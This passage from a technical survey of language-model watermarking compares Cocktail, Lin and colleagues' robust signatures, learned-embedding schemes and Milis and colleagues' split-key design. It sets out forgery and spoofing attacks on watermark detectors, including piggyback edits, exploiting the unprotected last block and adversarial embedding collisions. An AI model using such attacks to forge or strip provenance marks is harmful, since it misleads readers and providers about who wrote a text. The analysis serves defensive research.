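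The program derives the lists from a cleaned-up version of the text, so adding invisible characters, swapping in lookalike letters or changing case and spacing does not trigger a warning. The detector computes a z-score for each signal. High scores on both mean the text is intact, and a high robust score with a low fragile score means someone tampered with it. A low robust score means the detector finds no watermark. In one example, nine substitutions in a 200-token passage turned a cheerful description of Miami into a gloomy one. The robust score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, while the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78.

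Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B, with 500 texts for each combination of model and dataset. It flagged 89.5% to 100% of altered texts while wrongly flagging 1% of intact ones. The four ordinary watermarks in the comparison, each judged by its single score, flagged at most 23.1% of altered texts. Cocktail still attributed 78.9% to 92.4% of texts to the model after a paraphrasing program rewrote them.

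Both signals depend on word choice, so strengthening one can weaken the other. On news text from Llama, giving the robust signal four rounds for every round of the fragile one, instead of equal numbers, raised attribution after paraphrasing from 82.0% to 92.4% but lowered detection of reversed sentiment from 99.4% to 97.2%. Milis and colleagues similarly paired long and short contexts to detect rephrasing, but reported a negative result because the long-context signal lost more evidence of origin than the tampering test gained.

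Cocktail gives up public detection to get these results. Its detector needs both secret keys, and anyone who holds them can forge text that passes as intact, so outsiders have to trust the provider or whoever else runs the detector. Cocktail also has no cryptographic guarantee against forgery. Feng and colleagues argue that the fragile signal is hard to steal because its lists depend on the whole preceding text, but they did not test this. They accept that an attacker might learn the robust signal, as with existing watermarks, and expect the detector to label the resulting forgeries as tampered. That label would still wrongly identify the provider as the original source.

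The fragile signal also reacts to any visible rewording, whether or not it changes the meaning. *DualGuard* tries to separate these cases with two signals that a neural network has learned to keep similar on harmless text and different on malicious text. Cocktail is also less sensitive to edits near the end of a text, because they disturb few later tokens. Someone who reverses the meaning of an answer's last sentence may leave the fragile score high enough for the text to pass as intact. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the closing segments separately but leave this to future work.

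## Can a watermark be unforgeable and still survive edits?

Under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of forgery, an attacker succeeds by producing any message that the verifier accepts but the signer never signed. A watermark that tolerates edits has to accept such messages. Suppose a model writes "The council approved the plan" and a user changes "plan" to "scheme". The provider never signed the new sentence, so a detector robust to this edit must accept a forgery.

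The way out is to redefine forgery. The designer chooses a closeness rule, which is a stated test of whether two texts are similar enough to count as the same text after editing. An accepted text is then a forgery only if it is not close to anything the provider's model wrote. Lin and colleagues put the goal in one line. Write Φ(ζ, y) = 1 if a text ζ is close to an output y. For every efficient attacker, except with negligible probability,

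the detector accepts ζ ⟺ Φ(ζ, y) = 1 for some output y that the attacker has seen.

A watermark is unforgeable if every text that passes detection is close to text the model generated, and robust if every text close to generated text passes. Under the simplest rule, which uses Hamming distance, two strings are close if they have the same length and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions. With δ = 0, only exact copies pass, as with an ordinary signature.

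At the setting Fairoze et al. tested, a text must pass detection if it keeps 5,280 consecutive characters of genuine output, and it cannot pass if it shares fewer than 16 consecutive characters with that output. Their theorem doesn't determine whether a text between those two thresholds passes.

In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) want designers to decide, before building a watermark, which texts it should attribute to the model's provider. They imagine a ledger of every prompt and response, and a fixed rule that uses the ledger to determine whether a text is attributable. A watermark is faithful if its detector gives the same results without the ledger. Robustness and soundness then mean avoiding false negatives and false positives, respectively. Song and Shahabi conjectured that a watermark could be both unforgeable and usefully robust,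 and two months later they and Huijia Lin published a construction.

### The dispute over error correction

Fairoze et al. suggest extending their error-correcting code to cover the message as well as the signature, so that the detector could repair both after someone replaced, say, 10% of the words. Zhou and colleagues argue that designers should not adopt this because it would invite spoofing.

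Zhou and colleagues are right that a code repairs errors regardless of their meaning. In a piggyback spoofing attack, someone could change "safe" to "toxic", and the detector would still restore the original message, find its signature valid and accept the altered text.

Fairoze et al. are right that the attacker could still make only small changes. Nobody could put the provider's signature on a completely different message, and honest users could fix a typo without destroying the proof of origin. Leaving out the code doesn't stop small malicious edits either, since Bileve's signature still verifies when an attacker replaces a carrier token with another that hashes to the right bit.

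Replacing 10% of words would change about 30% of the 16-character blocks and make about 15% of the hidden bits wrong. Even an ideal error-correcting code would need more than twice as many bits to correct that many random errors. The provider would also have to give up chaining, because it spreads each edit through the rest of the signature.

Much of the harm that worries Zhou and colleagues comes from a detector that repairs the message and then reports only "true". The detector has already reconstructed the original words, so it could show them to the reader.

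### A signature that tolerates edits

Lin and colleagues build what they call a robust signature from an ordinary digital signature and a property-preserving hash, which Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019. Like an ordinary hash, a property-preserving hash produces a digest shorter than the text, but anyone can compare two digests to learn whether the texts are close, not only whether they are identical. The comparison must give the right answer even when an attacker knows the hash function and chooses both texts.

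To sign a text y, the provider computes the digest z = h(y) and signs it:

τ = Sign(sk, z), σ = (z, τ).

Here sk is the secret key, and the robust signature σ includes the digest z. To check a candidate text ζ against σ, the verifier uses the public key to confirm that τ is a valid signature on z. It then computes h(ζ) and compares it with z to test whether the two texts are close.

Suppose an attacker produces a pair (ζ, σ) that passes verification, although ζ is far from every text the provider signed with σ. If the provider never issued σ, the attacker has forged the ordinary signature. If the provider did issue σ, it was for some text y far from ζ, so the digest comparison wrongly judged the two texts close and the attacker has broken the hash. Both attacks are assumed to be infeasible. The proof works for any closeness rule that has a suitable hash.

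For Hamming distance, Lin and colleagues use a closely related digest made of error-correction data and an ordinary hash. The verifier uses the correction data to recover a short list of possible originals from the edited text, then uses the hash to identify the right one. This scheme again relies on error correction, but the provider has now signed the correction data.

### Chaining the blocks

A robust signature still has to be embedded in the text. Lin and colleagues treat text as a string of bits and have the model write it in long blocks of n bits. Each block after the first carries the robust signature of the block before it. The text that carries one signature is therefore signed in the next block, whereas in the scheme of Fairoze et al. carrier text is never signed.

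The detector slides a window of two blocks along the text, extracts a signature from the second block and checks it against the first. It accepts the text if any window passes. A text is sure to pass if it contains two consecutive blocks that are each close to the originals, so scattered substitutions don't prevent detection as long as no block has too many.

The detector can also require a longer chain of r blocks in a row. The first r − 1 must then be close to consecutive blocks of a single genuine response, so an attacker can't pass by combining blocks from different answers. However, more text has to survive editing for the watermark to be detected.

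Lin and colleagues hide the signatures using existing watermarks that can embed arbitrary bits, including that of Fairoze et al. This reuse explains why they list the scheme of Fairoze et al. among the few unforgeable watermarks but write elsewhere that it does not provide unforgeability. The first statement fits the complete scheme, in which accepted text must contain a message exactly as the provider signed it. The second concerns only the embedding method. Anyone who knows the public string r can use that method to hide bits in text, so hidden bits without a signature are not evidence of who wrote it.

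### Recovering the original wording

A closeness rule based on counting changes does not detect when an edit reverses the meaning of a text. If the rule allows even one altered word per block, an attacker can change Alan Turing's birth year from 1912 to 1950, and the robust signature will still verify. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single rule could capture every judgment about attribution.

They address this with a detector that also recovers the original text. Once the signature verifies, the detector uses the digest to find exactly which bits of the candidate text differ from the signed text, then flips them back to restore the provider's wording. This requires neither the model nor the prompt. In the Turing example, a reader would see "1912" beside "1950" and could judge whether the provider should be held responsible for the altered version. A second guarantee prevents an attacker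 from planting a false original. Except with negligible probability, any text the detector recovers is a genuine passage that the attacker had seen and approximately copied.

Recovery also shows which part of a long document came from the model, which a detector that only returns "true" does not. Lin and colleagues suggest that a teacher could use it to see what a student started from. But if detection is public, anyone could also undo certain redactions. If a user replaced a name with another of the same encoded length before posting an answer, the detector might restore the original name.

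### What the construction does not cover

Hamming distance counts only substitutions. Adding or deleting a word shifts everything after it, as does replacing a word with one that takes up a different number of bits. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not cover many ways of removing a watermark, but they believe signatures based on edit distance, which also counts insertions and deletions, are feasible.

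Golowich and Moitra (2024) have solved part of this problem with a code that hides bits in text. According to Lin and colleagues, a decoder can recover the bits after a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, but the code needs a larger alphabet. Its guarantee assumes that whoever edits the text has not seen other watermarked text. The code does not prevent forgery by itself, so it could replace the embedding method but not the robust signature.

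The detector tries every starting point in the candidate text, but it also needs whole blocks of the original. Someone who copies from the middle of an answer therefore has to take almost three blocks to be sure of including two complete ones.

The last block in each window is unprotected because its signature would come later. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this gap. It seems easy to exploit in the public version, since embedding requires only the public string r. An attacker could keep one genuine block, read its signature from the next block, and use another model to write a hostile block that carries the same signature. The two-block detector would accept the result, even though the provider's model wrote only half of it. Requiring ten blocks would reduce the exposed share to a tenth. The recovery step would not reveal the substitution, because it restores every block except the last.

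An ordinary signature stays the same size however long the message is, but a robust one must also include enough data to locate the edits. Tolerating changes to 10% of a block's bits requires correction data at least 47% as long as the block, and the best efficient codes need more. Using longer blocks doesn't help, because the signature grows with them.

The secret-key version tolerates a constant share of errors, but only in very unpredictable text. Its printed condition appears to contain a mistake, since it requires more than 2n bits of min-entropy in a block of n bits, which can hold at most n. Even a corrected condition would be demanding, because the embedding method works only if it gets fewer than a quarter of the hidden bits wrong, and that requires more than half a bit of Shannon entropy per bit of text. With 16-bit tokens, that is over 8 bits per token, whereas text with a perplexity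 of 10 has about 3.3.

The public-key version, which embeds bits as Fairoze et al. do, asks for much less entropy. Its tolerance, however, is at most on the order of

1 / (ℓ · log n),

where ℓ is the length of a piece of text that carries one hidden bit. Recording the position of each error takes about log n bits, and a block has room for only about n/ℓ hidden bits. The tolerated share of errors therefore shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer. The first piece of every block must also survive untouched, because the detector needs it to remove the mask.

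In each block, a 256-bit hash and a 328-bit signature would fill 584 pieces of 16 characters each, or 9,344 characters, before any correction data. Two such blocks come to more than 3,000 words. Lin and colleagues report no implementation or measurements, so the construction shows that a watermark can in principle be unforgeable and survive edits, but it does not provide a usable one.

### Closeness rules that follow meaning

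A learned measure of similarity might match what people mean by "the same" better than bit counting does. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) explores this idea for images. Its scheme uses a neural network to turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses the picture. The provider signs the embedding and hides both in the image. The detector extracts them, verifies the signature and compares the signed embedding with a new one computed from the image.

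The team proved that this gives a robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable watermark if its components are secure. The embedding is the weak component, because public detection gives attackers access to the network that computes it. The team measured how well networks separated altered copies of an image from unrelated images, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best version of SSCD, a network for finding copied images, scored 0.986. After an attack that changed each color value by at most 4 out of 255, it scored 0.057, meaning that it nearly always scored unrelated images as more alike than true copies. An attacker could use such a collision, in which different images get similar embeddings, to transfer a valid signature from one image to another.

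Lin and colleagues would replace the embedding with a property-preserving hash, which resists such collisions by design. But the available hashes measure distances between bits or pixel values, which don't reliably reflect what a picture shows. With text, too, designers can prove that a bit-counting rule is secure, but it treats a reversed meaning as a small change. A learned rule might detect the reversal, but attackers may be able to fool it.

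### Publishing half of a statistical watermark

Milis and colleagues studied how much a public detector would help someone forge a statistical watermark that doesn't use signatures. Their attackers took human-written answers, averaging 220 tokens, and tried to make a detector attribute them to Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024. Some attackers rephrased the answer with another model, and others replaced up to 10% of the words. The table shows how often they succeeded with a single-key watermark. The Gumbel-max design chooses tokens using keyed random numbers and preserves the model's probabilities on average.

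| Watermark and attack | No detector | Detector answers yes or no | Detector shows a score for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green list, word edits | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Gumbel-max, rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel-max, word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

The detailed scores are dangerous because an attacker can use them to choose words. A detector that anyone can run on their own computer necessarily exposes these scores. A provider could instead host a detector that returns only yes or no, but users would then have to send it their texts.

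Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys, one that the provider publishes and one that it keeps secret. For each token, the program picks one of the keys at random and uses it to embed the mark. Anyone can test for the public half. The provider tests both halves together and then compares their scores, which should be about equal in genuine text. An attacker guided by the public detector raises only the public score, and the imbalance reveals the forgery.

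Across 15 attack settings, an average of 52.5% of forgeries passed the public detector, but only 9.3% also passed both of the provider's tests. An attacker who knows about the comparison can succeed more often by stopping before the imbalance becomes obvious. With up to 20% of the words replaced, stopping early raised the success rate against the provider's tests from 18.8% to 44.7%. Milis and colleagues therefore don't claim the method is unforgeable, and its security depends on keeping the second key secret. Publishing only half the signal also weakens public detection. The public detector missed 9.0% of unedited watermarked texts, while the provider's combined test missed 1.7%.

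The comparison offers little protection against piggyback spoofing. Edits made without the detector's help weaken both halves about equally, so they leave no imbalance. After 2% of the words were randomly replaced, the provider's combined test still detected the watermark in 97.9% of texts. A genuine answer in which an attacker has changed one date would probably pass every test.

Outsiders also cannot run the comparison, although Milis and colleagues suggest that the provider could license it to regulators, investigators or online platforms. Without such licensing, the public detector's result would support the forgery in the court case that Fairoze et al. imagine, and the provider could rebut it only with a private test that it ran itself.
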